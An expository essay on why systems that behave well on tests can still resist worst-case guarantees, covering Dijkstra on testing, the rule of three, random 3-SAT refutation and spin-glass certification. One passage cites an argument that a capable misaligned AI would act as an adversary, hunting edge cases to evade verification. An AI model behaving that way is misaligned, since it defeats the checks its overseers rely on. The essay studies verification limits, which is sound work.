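# Why easy typical compliance can coexist with hard worst-case guarantees

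## Good behaviour on tests and guarantees for every input

Computer scientists, statisticians and safety engineers distinguish between a system that does what its designers require in nearly every situation and one that does so in every situation. They treat these as separate standards because evidence for the first is usually easy to get, while evidence for the second can be very hard or impossible to get. The difference matters wherever someone has to decide whether a long run of good results is enough, as in logic and optimization, the testing of software and aircraft, and more recently the evaluation of AI systems.

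A program that accepts 60-bit strings could give the right answer on all of them except one, on which it deletes the user's files. There are 2^60 such strings, or about 1.15 × 10^18. A tester who tries a million of them at random has about a 9 in 10 trillion chance of hitting the bad one, and will almost certainly report a perfect score. A colleague who reads the source code may find the fault in under a minute, since it could be a single line that deletes the files when the input equals that string.

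A *violation* is an input on which a system fails its requirement. The program has exactly one. The *violation probability* is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution is a violation, which here is 1 in 2^60 if all strings are equally likely. A system shows *typical compliance* if it meets the requirement on nearly all inputs drawn from a stated distribution. A *worst-case guarantee* is a justified claim that it meets the requirement on every input in a stated set. The program shows typical compliance, but its one violation rules out a worst-case guarantee for all strings. A *certificate* is evidence, checkable in reasonable time, that a stated set contains no violation. If a programmer deletes the offending line, a short argument that the remaining code is right for every string would be a certificate, but a million passed tests would not be.

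In logical terms the two standards differ in their quantifier, "almost all" against "all":

- Typical compliance: for x drawn from the distribution D, the probability that x is a violation is at most some small number ε.
- Worst-case guarantee: for all x in the set S, x is not a violation.

The violation probability depends on how inputs are drawn, and the guarantee depends on the set S it covers. If users paste in strings from a file that happens to contain the bad one, their violation probability is far higher than 1 in 2^60. A guarantee over S holds for every distribution on S, including distributions nobody thought of, and this is a large part of its value.

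Programmers need a guarantee for every input even though hardly any of those inputs will ever come up, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra explained. *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) describes a machine at Dijkstra's university that could multiply two 27-bit integers, which makes 2^54 possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years, so the multiplier would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life. Nobody knows in advance which ones it will perform and, more importantly, a programmer who writes "the product" does not want to know. The programmer reasons about any two numbers, and that reasoning is safe only if the multiplier is right for any two numbers. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra defended the requirement as necessary for this abstraction, though he granted that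 it looks "extreme and ridiculous" at first sight.

Dijkstra concluded that sampling is hopeless as long as the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, because the tests may miss whole classes of critical cases. He therefore remarked that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs but "never to show ...". Avoiding this problem requires looking at the mechanism's internal structure.

Taken literally, the remark is too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay that borrows it for a title, points out that trying every input of a finite set does prove the absence of bugs on that set. A function that works for any date within 10,000 years of today has only about 7.3 million possible inputs, which a computer can run through quickly. Faster hardware also helps. At a billion multiplications a second, Dijkstra's 2^54 cases would take about seven months.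 At a billion runs a second, the 60-bit program would take 37 years, or about two weeks on a thousand machines. But every extra bit of input doubles the time, and testing all pairs of 64-bit numbers at the same speed would take some 10^22 years.

Inspecting a trained network also has limits, because nobody wrote its rules line by line and there is usually no suspicious line to find. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) observes that engineers can verify ordinary hardware and software using mathematical models of how they run, but validate machine-learning systems mainly by testing.

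### Why absence is harder to show than presence

If someone gives the tester the bad string, one run of the program is enough to confirm that it is bad. A table of all 2^60 results would prove that the program has no bad string, but nobody could check it. A short proof might or might not exist.

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does this program have a violation?" is in NP if the program itself runs quickly, because a string that causes a violation is the evidence. coNP is the class of questions for which every "no" has such evidence. It includes "Is this program free of violations?", because one string that causes a violation shows that the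 answer is no.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* makes the same point with logic formulas. To show that a formula can be true, it is enough to give one assignment of true and false to its variables that makes it true. To show that it is true under every assignment, one has to account for 2^n assignments for n variables, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP are different classes, but this has not been proved. If they are right, then in any format of quickly checkable proof, some violation-free programs will have only enormously long proofs. Others, such as the 60-bit program with its bad line deleted, may have very short ones.

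A short proof can also exist but be hard to find. For example, the factorization 8,051 = 83 × 97 proves that 8,051 has no divisor between 2 and 80. Anyone can check the multiplication and confirm that 83 and 97 are prime. Since a number has only one prime factorization, 8,051 has no other divisors except 1 and itself. Questions of this kind have a short proof whether the answer is yes or no, but for numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method for ordinary computers finds the factors in a reasonable time.

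Reading code can run into the same trouble. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo give a small function that stops with an error when x equals complex(y), where "complex" is a calculation too messy to solve on paper. The slides' remedy combines running the code with reading it. The tester runs the function on random values, say x = 33 and y = 42, and finds that complex(42) is 567. Running it again with x = 567 and y = 42 triggers the error. This works because x stands alone on one side of the comparison. Suppose instead that the 60-bit program misbehaved when a cryptographic hash of its input, a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, equalled some fixed value. The tester could read the exact condition for failure and still not know which string meets it, or whether any does, without trying every string.

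Guarantees are not necessarily hopeless when the problem of finding a violation is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. NP-hardness concerns the hardest instances. Unless P = NP (every problem in NP has a fast solution), no fast method gets all instances right, but most instances may still be easy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the satisfiability of logic formulas, the standard NP-hard problem, as one that algorithms solve quickly in the average case or on many instances of practical interest. *Reasons to care* (2013), an essay on the P versus NP question, allows that one can posit a world where P ≠ NP but every NP problem is easy on average.

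In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson replies to this sort of optimism that it depends on what one means by "most". He thinks it is almost certainly possible to generate formulas from a distribution under which almost all of them are hard, and modern cryptography rests on that assumption. So a proof that certification is NP-hard for some class of systems doesn't show whether the systems people build are among the hard ones.

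### What a clean record is worth

Testing does buy something, and statisticians can put a figure on it. Call a set of tests in which no violation turned up a *clean record*. Suppose a tester runs n independent tests, all drawn from the same distribution, on a system with violation probability p. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. How large could p be before a clean record would be surprising, in the sense of having a chance below 5%? The boundary lies where

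(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, solve as p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Taking logarithms gives a form that fits in the head. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and the right-hand side is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

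For n = 1,000, the exact formula gives 0.00299 and the rule gives 0.003. A thousand tests without a violation are therefore consistent with a violation probability of up to about 3 in 1,000. A system that fails with probability 1 in 1,000 would pass all 1,000 tests about 37% of the time.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30 as a reminder to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality in their series of operations. Very small samples need the exact formula, which can give a surprisingly weak bound even when no adverse events occur. Carter and Woolson consider a cancer drug that causes some hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. To conclude with 90% confidence that an added protective therapy brings the rate below 31%, seven patients must receive it without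 any of them losing hearing.

The 3/n figure is also only an upper limit on the failure rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety work, warns that using 3/n to assign frequencies to side effects nobody saw in trials can make them look more common than they are. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object more generally to using such cautious upper limits in later decisions. They prefer to state prior beliefs openly and update them on the clean test record. Even supposedly neutral priors require a choice, since they can give different answers. After 1,000 clean tests, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of about 1 in 1,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard option, gives about half that. Stating prior beliefs openly seems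 right, though there may be little prior knowledge to state about a new kind of system.

None of these refinements extends a guarantee from almost all inputs to every input. After a million random tests of the 60-bit program with no violations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million on the violation probability. That bound is true, but it can't rule out a bad string, because a single bad string contributes only 1 in 2^60, which is more than a trillion times smaller. Lowering the bound to 1 in 2^60, even at 95% confidence, takes about 3 × 2^60 random tests, three times as many as trying every string once.

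Small failure rates also add up in systems with many components. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is right with probability p, the whole is right with probability p^N. With a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be right, the whole has a 37% chance of being right. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) finds that probabilistic guarantees are more feasible than worst-case ones for complex systems, but difficult to integrate when reasoning about larger systems that combine AI with traditional software.

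### Rarity, computation and adversaries

A guarantee can be hard to get because violations are rare, because proving their absence takes too much computation, or because an adversary picks the input. Real cases tend to mix these difficulties, which have different remedies. Random testing misses violations in the 60-bit program because they are rare, but reading the code reveals them. Reading the code doesn't help with the hashed version, where the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

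*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) distinguishes an information barrier (a verifier sees only finitely many inputs) from a computation barrier (deciding the property takes too long). To illustrate the information barrier, Agarwal considers classifiers that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 whenever it exceeds a threshold θ. A classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A classifier with threshold 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with threshold 0.06 is not, yet they agree on every input except those between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that never tests an input in that gap cannot tell them apart, and n tests always leave some gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. Agarwal infers that no fast verifier can certify every aligned system without ever certifying a misaligned one.

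But the proof requires the verdict to depend only on the answers to those questions. Under Agarwal's definition, a verifier receives the system itself, so it can read θ directly from one of these classifiers. The information barrier therefore applies to a verifier that can only query the system, while one that can also inspect and understand its internals faces only the computation barrier.

When there is an adversary, the risk from a small violation probability depends on what the adversary can see and compute. A probability of one in 2^60 is negligible if inputs arrive at random, but someone who has read the program, or who planted the bad string, can enter it on the first attempt. A stranger without the code has to guess blindly, as the tester did, and has the same 9 in 10 trillion chance of finding the string after a million tries. In the hashed version, even reading the code doesn't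 help much.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that a highly capable AI system with objectives at odds with human values would itself act as the adversary, seeking out edge cases until every deployment became a worst case. Good average behaviour would then not be reassuring, whereas it is for the sorting method Quicksort, which is slow on a few inputs but fast in practice. The argument applies only to systems with both such objectives and the skill to find the edge cases.

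Good typical behaviour can coexist with hard guarantees. The stronger claim examined here is that a guarantee is hardest to obtain in the regime where a system behaves best. The 60-bit program does not support this claim. Its behaviour is nearly perfect and random testing is useless, but a person who reads the code can tell within a minute whether it ever fails. For random formulas, image classifiers and flight software, the claim has to be tested case by case, by checking whether guarantees become harder to obtain as typical behaviour improves.

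## Random logic formulas: almost surely unsatisfiable, yet hard to refute

In 3-SAT, the standard form of the satisfiability problem, a formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". Each clause contains three variables and rules out exactly one of the eight ways to set them. An assignment, which gives every variable a value, satisfies the formula if it satisfies every clause. To generate a random formula with n variables and m clauses, a computer picks three variables at random for each clause and tosses a coin for each variable to decide whether it appears as "is true" or "is false". The ratio m/n is the *clause density*.

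Such a formula can serve as a check that every assignment is supposed to fail. A satisfying assignment is then a violation, and *refutation* means certifying that none exists.

In a random formula with 10,000 variables and 100,000 three-variable clauses, a given assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so it satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)^100,000, or about 10^-5799. If we count a satisfying assignment as a violation, testing random assignments will almost certainly never find one. We can also bound the chance that any violation exists. There are 2^10,000 assignments, or about 10^3010, so the expected number of violations is about 10^3010 × 10^-5799 = 10^-2789. The chance that at least one exists can't be larger than that, so the formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable. *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (2026) uses the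 same bound for n variables and m clauses of k variables each, 2^n × (1 − 2^-k)^m.

### Why the belief is not a certificate

The figure of 10^-2789 applies only if the formula was drawn at random. A stranger who supplies a formula may have picked a secret assignment first and then, for each clause, chosen only among the seven sign patterns that the assignment satisfies. The 100,000 clauses would still look random, and a million random tests would still find no violation, but the secret assignment is a violation that the stranger knows. This crude method leaves a trace, since a clause's sign for a variable agrees with the secret assignment four times out of seven, but more careful planting can hide it.

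Hsieh, Mohanty and Xu (2021), in *Certifying solution geometry in random CSPs*, give a definition that captures the difference. Let f be a quantity of interest, here the number of satisfying assignments. An algorithm A certifies that f is at most C if

- for every formula, f is at most the number that A outputs, and
- for a random formula, A outputs at most C with high probability.

An algorithm that prints "zero violations" whenever it sees 100,000 clauses on 10,000 variables meets the second condition but fails the first, because it would be right about nearly every random formula but wrong about the stranger's formula.

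A low violation probability, by contrast, is easy to prove, whoever wrote the file. For a random formula of this size, going down the list and keeping each clause that shares no variable with those already kept leaves well over 2,000 clauses. Because these clauses have no variables in common, a random assignment satisfies each one independently with probability 7/8, so it satisfies them all with probability at most (7/8)^2,000, about 10^-116. Anyone can check this in seconds. Typical compliance therefore has a short proof here, and all the difficulty lies in extending the result from almost every assignment to every assignment.

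### The point where violations disappear

The expected number of violations (satisfying assignments) drops below one at a density of about 5.19 clauses per variable, but random formulas stop having violations at a lower density. Physicists predicted that this happens at about 4.267 clauses per variable, or some 42,700 clauses for 10,000 variables. Between the two densities, nearly all formulas have no satisfying assignments, but a few have so many that they keep the average above one.

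Until 2026 nobody had proved that random 3-SAT has a fixed threshold. Carenini then proved it for every clause length from three upwards, and OpenAI gave another proof, which *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) rewrites for human readers. In *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026) proved that the 3-SAT threshold is at most 4.26678429403, the value physicists had predicted. Nobody has yet proved that the threshold equals that value, although Ding, Sly and Sun had already proved the physicists' prediction exact for sufficiently long clauses.

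*The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* (Panchenko, 2026) shows that, at any fixed density above the threshold, with high probability every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses. The formula therefore stays unsatisfiable after a small enough share of its clauses is deleted. Panchenko extended an argument that OpenAI had developed for 3-SAT, after ChatGPT pointed it out.

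Testing random assignments can't show which side of the satisfiability threshold a formula is on. At density 3, a formula with 10,000 variables has an astronomical number of satisfying assignments, but a random assignment has only about a 10^-1740 chance of being one of them. At density 5, there are almost surely none. In practice, a tester would find no satisfying assignment at either density.

### Refuting a formula with eigenvalues

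To refute a formula without trying every assignment, one can turn the clauses into arithmetic. Call a variable or its negation, as it appears in a clause, a literal, and write +1 for a true literal and −1 for a false one. A clause with literals a, b and c then has the value

7/8 + (a + b + c)/8 − (ab + bc + ca)/8 + abc/8

which is 0 if all three literals are false and 1 otherwise. Hsieh and colleagues use this expansion to separate the part with abc from the rest. Let L be the average of a + b + c over all clauses, Q the average of ab + bc + ca, and C the average of abc. If an assignment satisfies every clause, the average value is 1, and therefore

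L − Q + C = 1.

In a random formula, each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, and with enough clauses no assignment should make L, Q or C far from zero. The refuter has to prove this for all assignments at once.

L is largest when each variable takes the value, true or false, that satisfies more of the clauses containing it. Counting these clauses for each variable therefore gives the maximum exactly. With a million clauses on 10,000 variables, it is about 0.14.

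Q can be written as a quadratic expression in the assignment, using an n-by-n table whose entry for two variables is the sum of the signs of the clauses that contain both. Mohanty, O'Donnell and Paredes (2019), in *The SDP value for random two-eigenvalue CSPs*, explain that the standard way to bound such an expression is to let the variables be any real numbers whose squares add up to n, instead of only +1 and −1. The maximum over this larger set is n times the table's largest eigenvalue, which a computer can find quickly. Random signs mostly cancel, so the eigenvalue is small. With a million clauses, Q is at most about 0.24 in absolute value.

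C is the hard part, because eigenvalues belong to two-way tables and abc involves three variables. The way round this takes three steps.

1. Group the clauses by their first variable. For variable i, let S_i be the signed sum of the products of the other two variables. Then m × C is the sum of x_i × S_i over all i, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (m × C)² ≤ n × (sum of all S_i²).
2. Multiply out the squares. Each pair of clauses with the same first variable contributes a product of four variables, x_j x_k from one clause and x_j′ x_k′ from the other. File it in a new table under row (j, j′) and column (k, k′). This table has n² rows and n² columns, and nearly all its entries are zero.
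3. Compute the table's largest singular value σ, which plays the part of the eigenvalue. Clauses paired with themselves contribute m, and all the other pairs contribute at most n² × σ. Hence C² ≤ n/m + n³σ/m².

The table has about m²/n³ nonzero entries per row. With ten million clauses, that is 100 per row, so the signs mostly cancel and σ is about 20. C is then at most roughly 0.45, L at most 0.04 and Q at most 0.08. These bounds add up to less than 1, so no assignment satisfies the formula. The calculation also shows that every assignment fails at least about 5% of the clauses. *Strongly Refuting Random CSP without Literals* (2026) uses the term *strong* refutation for a proof like this, which rules out even assignments that satisfy nearly all the clauses.

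With 100,000 clauses, the average row has 0.01 nonzero entries. A single nonzero entry makes σ at least 1, and the inequality then shows only that C is at most about 10. This is useless, because C is an average of numbers that are +1 or −1, so it can never exceed 1. The method starts to work when m²/n³ reaches 1, at m = n^1.5. That is 1,000,000 clauses here, though constants and logarithms raise the real figure to a few million by this crude estimate. In October 2026, Chan and Xu still gave about √n clauses per variable, or n^1.5 clauses in total, as the lowest density with a known polynomial-time strong refutation (*Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density*, 2026).

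These inequalities hold whether or not the formula is random. Randomness only explains why σ is usually small. If the formula has a planted solution, L − Q + C equals 1 for that assignment, so the computed bounds cannot add up to less than 1, and the refuter correctly reports no refutation.

### Sum-of-squares proofs

The eigenvalue bound is a special case of a more general kind of proof. Suppose three constraints on ±1 variables require that x equals y, that y equals z, and that x differs from z. An assignment that met them all would make xy + yz − xz equal to 3. But

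(x − y + z)² = 3 − 2(xy + yz − xz)

and a square is never negative, so xy + yz − xz is at most 1.5. This is a *sum-of-squares* proof. Its *degree* is the highest number of variables multiplied together in it, here two. If a proof of degree d exists, a computer can find it in time about n^O(d), by a method called semidefinite programming.

To show that no proof of degree d exists, theorists construct a *pseudo-expectation*. It assigns a number to each product of at most d variables, as if that number were the product's average over the satisfying assignments, even when there are none. It must assign 1 to the constant 1, treat every x² as 1, and never assign a negative value to a square. A proof of degree d uses only these rules and the clauses, so if the pseudo-expectation satisfies them all, no such proof can reach a contradiction.

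This works for 3-SAT because four of a clause's seven satisfying patterns have an odd number of true literals. If you pick one of those four at random, each literal is true with probability 1/2 and any two literals are independent, a property theorists call *pairwise uniformity*. L and Q then average to zero, while abc is always +1. All the evidence against the formula is therefore in C, the part that needed n^1.5 clauses. Mohanty and colleagues report that for such problems polynomial-time sum-of-squares fails below a density of about √(n/log n). At a constant density such as 10, the degree must grow in proportion to n.

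In not-all-equal 3-SAT, where a clause also forbids all three literals from being true, pairs of variables provide evidence that a formula is unsatisfiable. Mohanty and colleagues describe random formulas of this type in which each variable appears in exactly c clauses. These are unsatisfiable when c is at least 8, and the basic eigenvalue method proves it when c is at least 14. The two thresholds differ by less than a factor of two, whereas for ordinary 3-SAT the gap grows without limit as n grows.

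### Does better behaviour make refutation harder?

Between the threshold and n^1.5 clauses, a refutation algorithm can compensate for having fewer clauses by running longer. For clauses with k variables, *Certifiable Near-Optimality* (Anderson, Manohar and Xu, 2026) states that about (n/ℓ)^(k/2) × ℓ clauses are enough for a running time of n^O(ℓ), where the user chooses ℓ. For 3-SAT this is n^1.5/√ℓ clauses, so using a tenth as many clauses requires an ℓ a hundred times larger. Sum-of-squares lower bounds match this tradeoff up to logarithmic factors.

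For 10,000 variables, leaving out constants and logarithms, the trade-off looks like this:

| Clauses | Violation probability | Expected number of violations | ℓ needed | Steps, n^ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10^-2900 | 10^111 | 400 | 10^1600 |
| 100,000 | 10^-5799 | 10^-2789 | 100 | 10^400 |
| 300,000 | 10^-17,398 | 10^-14,387 | 11 | 10^44 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^-57,992 | 10^-54,982 | 1 | 10^4 |

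The formula with 100,000 clauses would take some 10^400 steps. That beats trying all 10^3010 assignments by a huge factor and is still hopeless.

Further down the table, the gatekeeper gets stricter and the guarantee gets easier to prove. Refutation is hardest just above the threshold, where the margin is smallest, so guarantees are not hardest where behaviour is best. But typical behaviour does not reveal the hard zone, because a violation probability of 10^-2900 already looks negligible.

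Changing the formula's size instead of its density also produces the claimed pattern. At density 10, going from 1,000 variables to 100,000 cuts the violation probability from 10^-580 to 10^-57,992, while the ℓ needed for certification rises from 10 to 1,000. But size causes both effects, and at any given size extra clauses still help. Anyone who finds a correlation between good behaviour and hard-to-obtain guarantees in another field should check whether the well-behaved systems are bigger.

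An efficient algorithm can sometimes prove part of a guarantee when no known efficient algorithm can prove all of it. Hsieh and colleagues gave one that certifies an upper bound on the number of satisfying assignments at densities too low for known efficient refutation. At density n^0.25, the bound is about exp(n^0.875), a vanishing share of the 2^n assignments. They can also certify that any satisfying assignment must set close to half of the variables to true. Neither result rules out a satisfying assignment, but together they narrow down where one could be.

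### Formulas that are only half random

A refutation method that needs every part of the formula to be random may fail if someone has tampered with it. Theorists therefore study *semirandom* formulas, in which an adversary controls one part and the rest is random. In Feige's model, the adversary chooses which variables appear together in each clause, and coin tosses decide which of them are negated. Refuting these formulas involves essentially the same tradeoff between number of clauses and running time as refuting fully random ones.

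Anderson and colleagues treat the reverse case, in which the structure is random and an adversary picks the signs after seeing it. The adversary can make the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable, so asking only for a refutation or only for a solution makes little sense. Their algorithm returns an assignment and a number α such that, for every formula, random or not, no assignment satisfies more than a fraction α of the clauses. If the structure is random and there are enough clauses for the chosen ℓ, the fraction satisfied by the returned assignment is within about 1/√ℓ of α, plus a term that vanishes as n grows, so α certifies that the assignment is close to the best possible.

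The algorithm first computes a pseudo-expectation, which supplies α. It then fixes a few variables, trying all possible values, until the remaining variables are almost uncorrelated in the pseudo-expectation. It can then set the remaining variables one at a time and lose little.

Earlier algorithms give the same kind of guarantee. For a fully random formula with enough clauses, refutation shows that no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of them, and an assignment that reaches 7/8 is easy to find. For a planted formula, the algorithm recovers a satisfying assignment, which is optimal. However, if α comes out at 1 and the assignment satisfies 99.9% of the clauses, a gatekeeper knows that the assignment is near-best but not whether a violation exists.

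Formulas are manageable when an adversary chooses either the signs or the structure and the other is random. Anderson and colleagues conclude that worst-case hardness comes from "collusion" between the two, meaning that the adversary has to fit the signs to the structure. This holds only for formulas with enough clauses, since at density 10 even a fully random formula is hard to refute.

### Theorems, conjectures and the results of 2026

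The proven hardness results all concern particular methods, including the sum-of-squares bounds and a result on the search for satisfying assignments. When the clause length k is large, satisfying assignments exist up to a density of about 2^k ln 2, but the best known efficient algorithm finds them only up to about 2^k ln k/k. In *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*, Bresler and Huang (2021) proved that algorithms based on low-degree polynomials, a class that includes the best known one, fail beyond about 4.9 times the latter density.

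Such a bound may not apply to a different method. Gaussian elimination, the standard school method for solving linear equations, quickly refutes random systems of parity equations that sum-of-squares cannot refute efficiently. It fails when the task is to rule out assignments that satisfy nearly all the equations. But *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives an algorithm that does this for certain systems in time 2^O(n/log n), while sum-of-squares needs 2^Ω(n), meaning at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0.

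Feige's hypothesis is the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can refute random 3-SAT at constant density. It will probably remain unproven for some time, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Yu (2026), in *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs*, describes a broader conjecture, that efficient strong refutation of random k-SAT is impossible below about n^(k/2) clauses. Li, Ren and Zhong (2026), in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator*, make an even stronger assumption, that random formulas cannot be refuted even by an efficient checker that is given a proof from outside. Short certificates would then not exist at all, rather than just being hard to find.

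In October 2026, AI systems overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT requires time 2^(εn) for some constant ε > 0. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that beats this bound. According to *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026), an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm without human input, and the proof has been checked by computer. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of any 3-SAT formula, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives their running time as 2^O(n log log n/√log n).

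A count of zero is a refutation, so the new algorithms also refute random formulas at density 10, and for large enough n they do so faster than any sum-of-squares proof could. The sum-of-squares lower bounds still hold, but they no longer mark the limit of what algorithms can do at constant density.

"Large enough" here means far too large to occur in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the better of OpenAI's two algorithms amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. For random 3-SAT at the threshold, Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, found that the proof guarantees no speed-up unless the number of variables exceeds 2^(5 × 10^11). Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm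 so that, for formulas with one clause per variable, it gives a speed-up from about 2^420 clauses on, which is still far more clauses than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Feige's hypothesis is also consistent with the new algorithms, since it concerns polynomial time and they run in just under exponential time. Brunner and colleagues show that the same is true of the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990, and that it supports most of the lower bounds theorists had derived from the refuted conjecture, with slightly smaller exponents.

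Chan and Xu, who used AI to work out technical details, disproved the quantum version of Feige's hypothesis by showing how to refute random quantum 3-SAT in polynomial time at a large enough constant density. Quantum constraints have the same pairwise uniformity as ordinary clauses, but the proof relies on the fact that the order in which one applies them matters, which is not true of ordinary clauses.

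## The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass: near-best solutions that cannot be certified

For a random formula with many clauses per variable, finding a near-best assignment is trivial, but proving that nothing better exists is hard. The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick problem is named after the two physicists who introduced it in 1975 as a model of disordered magnets. Its near-best solutions are also easier to find than to certify, but finding them takes ingenuity.

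Suppose n people have to split up between two rooms. A symmetric table, or matrix, W holds a number for each pair, positive if the two get on and negative if they don't. Let x_i be +1 if person i goes into one room and −1 if the person goes into the other. The score of an assignment x is

(1/n) × (the sum of W_ij x_i x_j over all i and j).

The score rises when friends share a room or enemies are apart. In the random version, the numbers come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/n. This scaling keeps the best score roughly constant as n grows. The problem is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices, and Montanari (2019) notes in *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* that even approximating the best score is hard.

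Let the requirement be that no assignment scores above some bound B, so that a violation is an assignment that does. Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, contrast two tasks. A search algorithm outputs an assignment with a high score. A certification algorithm outputs a number that no assignment exceeds, whatever the matrix. Hence

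score found by search ≤ true maximum ≤ certified bound.

Search finds a lower bound on the true maximum, while certification proves an upper bound. Trying all 2^n assignments would make both bounds exact, but would take far too long.

### Scores from 0 to 2

A random assignment scores about 0. With 10,000 people, the typical deviation is 0.014.

Rounding the top eigenvector of W, the direction in which W stretches vectors the most, gives a much better assignment. For a large random matrix, the stretching factor, or eigenvalue, is close to 2. If the x_i could be any real numbers whose squares add up to n, the top eigenvector would be the best choice and would score about 2. Rounding each entry to +1 or −1 according to its sign lowers the score. The entries behave like draws from a bell curve, so the squared cosine of the angle between the eigenvector and its rounded version is about 2/π. The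 rounded version keeps that fraction of the score, for a total of about 4/π, or 1.273.

The true maximum is about 1.526. The physicist Giorgio Parisi proposed a formula for it in 1979, and the mathematician Michel Talagrand proved the formula more than 25 years later.

The simplest certificate is the largest eigenvalue, about 2. As in the refutation of formulas, allowing any real numbers can only raise the maximum, so no assignment scores more than this eigenvalue.

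For random matrices, a counting argument gives a lower figure. With 10,000 people, a given assignment scores above 1.7 with probability about 10^-3140. There are about 10^3010 assignments, so the chance that any of them scores above 1.7 is at most about 10^-130. As with random formulas, this argument depends on how the matrix was drawn, so it is not a certificate. For the same reason, *A Tight Degree 4 Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Kunisky and Bandeira, 2019) does not count an algorithm as certifying a bound if it always prints a number slightly above 1.526.

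### How search reaches the true maximum

Montanari's algorithm starts with every coordinate near 0 and moves them all towards +1 or −1 in many small steps. At each step it multiplies W by a vector computed from the earlier steps, so that each coordinate gets a push from all the others. Reusing the same matrix creates echoes, because person 1 affects person 2, who then affects person 1, so the algorithm subtracts a correction that cancels them. The pushes then behave like fresh random noise at every step, which makes it possible to calculate in advance how the score will grow. How far a coordinate moves depends on its current value, by a rule that comes from the same equation as Parisi's formula. At the end nearly all coordinates are close to +1 or −1, so rounding them changes the score only slightly.

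Montanari proved that for any ε > 0 this reaches at least a fraction 1 − ε of the true maximum with high probability. The running time is C(ε) × n², where C(ε) depends on the accuracy but not on n. Since the matrix has n² entries, this is about as fast as possible. The running time excludes solving Parisi's equation, which is reasonable because the solution is the same for every random matrix.

When Montanari published the algorithm, its guarantee assumed a conjecture about the overlap between two assignments drawn at random with a strong bias toward high scores. The overlap is 0 if the two agree on half of the coordinates and 1 if they are identical or exactly opposite. Physicists believed the conjecture, which says that the possible overlaps fill an interval starting at 0, with no gaps. They call this property full replica symmetry breaking. A gap would suggest that the good assignments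 form separate clusters, which theorists take as a sign that search is hard.

The conjecture has now been proved. Zhou first proved it for temperatures just below the critical one, where temperature measures how weakly the draw favours high scores, in *Existence of Full Replica Symmetry Breaking for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Model* (2025). Montanari's guarantee needs the property at all sufficiently low temperatures. Lopatto proved it for every temperature below the critical one, with the assistance of language models, in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2026), and later gave a second proof in *Parisi measure of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with external field* (2026).

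### Hiding a better assignment

Bandeira and colleagues argue that no efficient algorithm can certify a bound below 2. Suppose an algorithm certified a bound of 1.8 for nearly all random matrices. A certified bound must hold for every matrix, so if someone hid an assignment that scores 1.9 in a matrix, the algorithm would have to output at least 1.9. Its output would therefore distinguish random matrices from matrices with a hidden assignment. If no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two, then none can certify 1.8.

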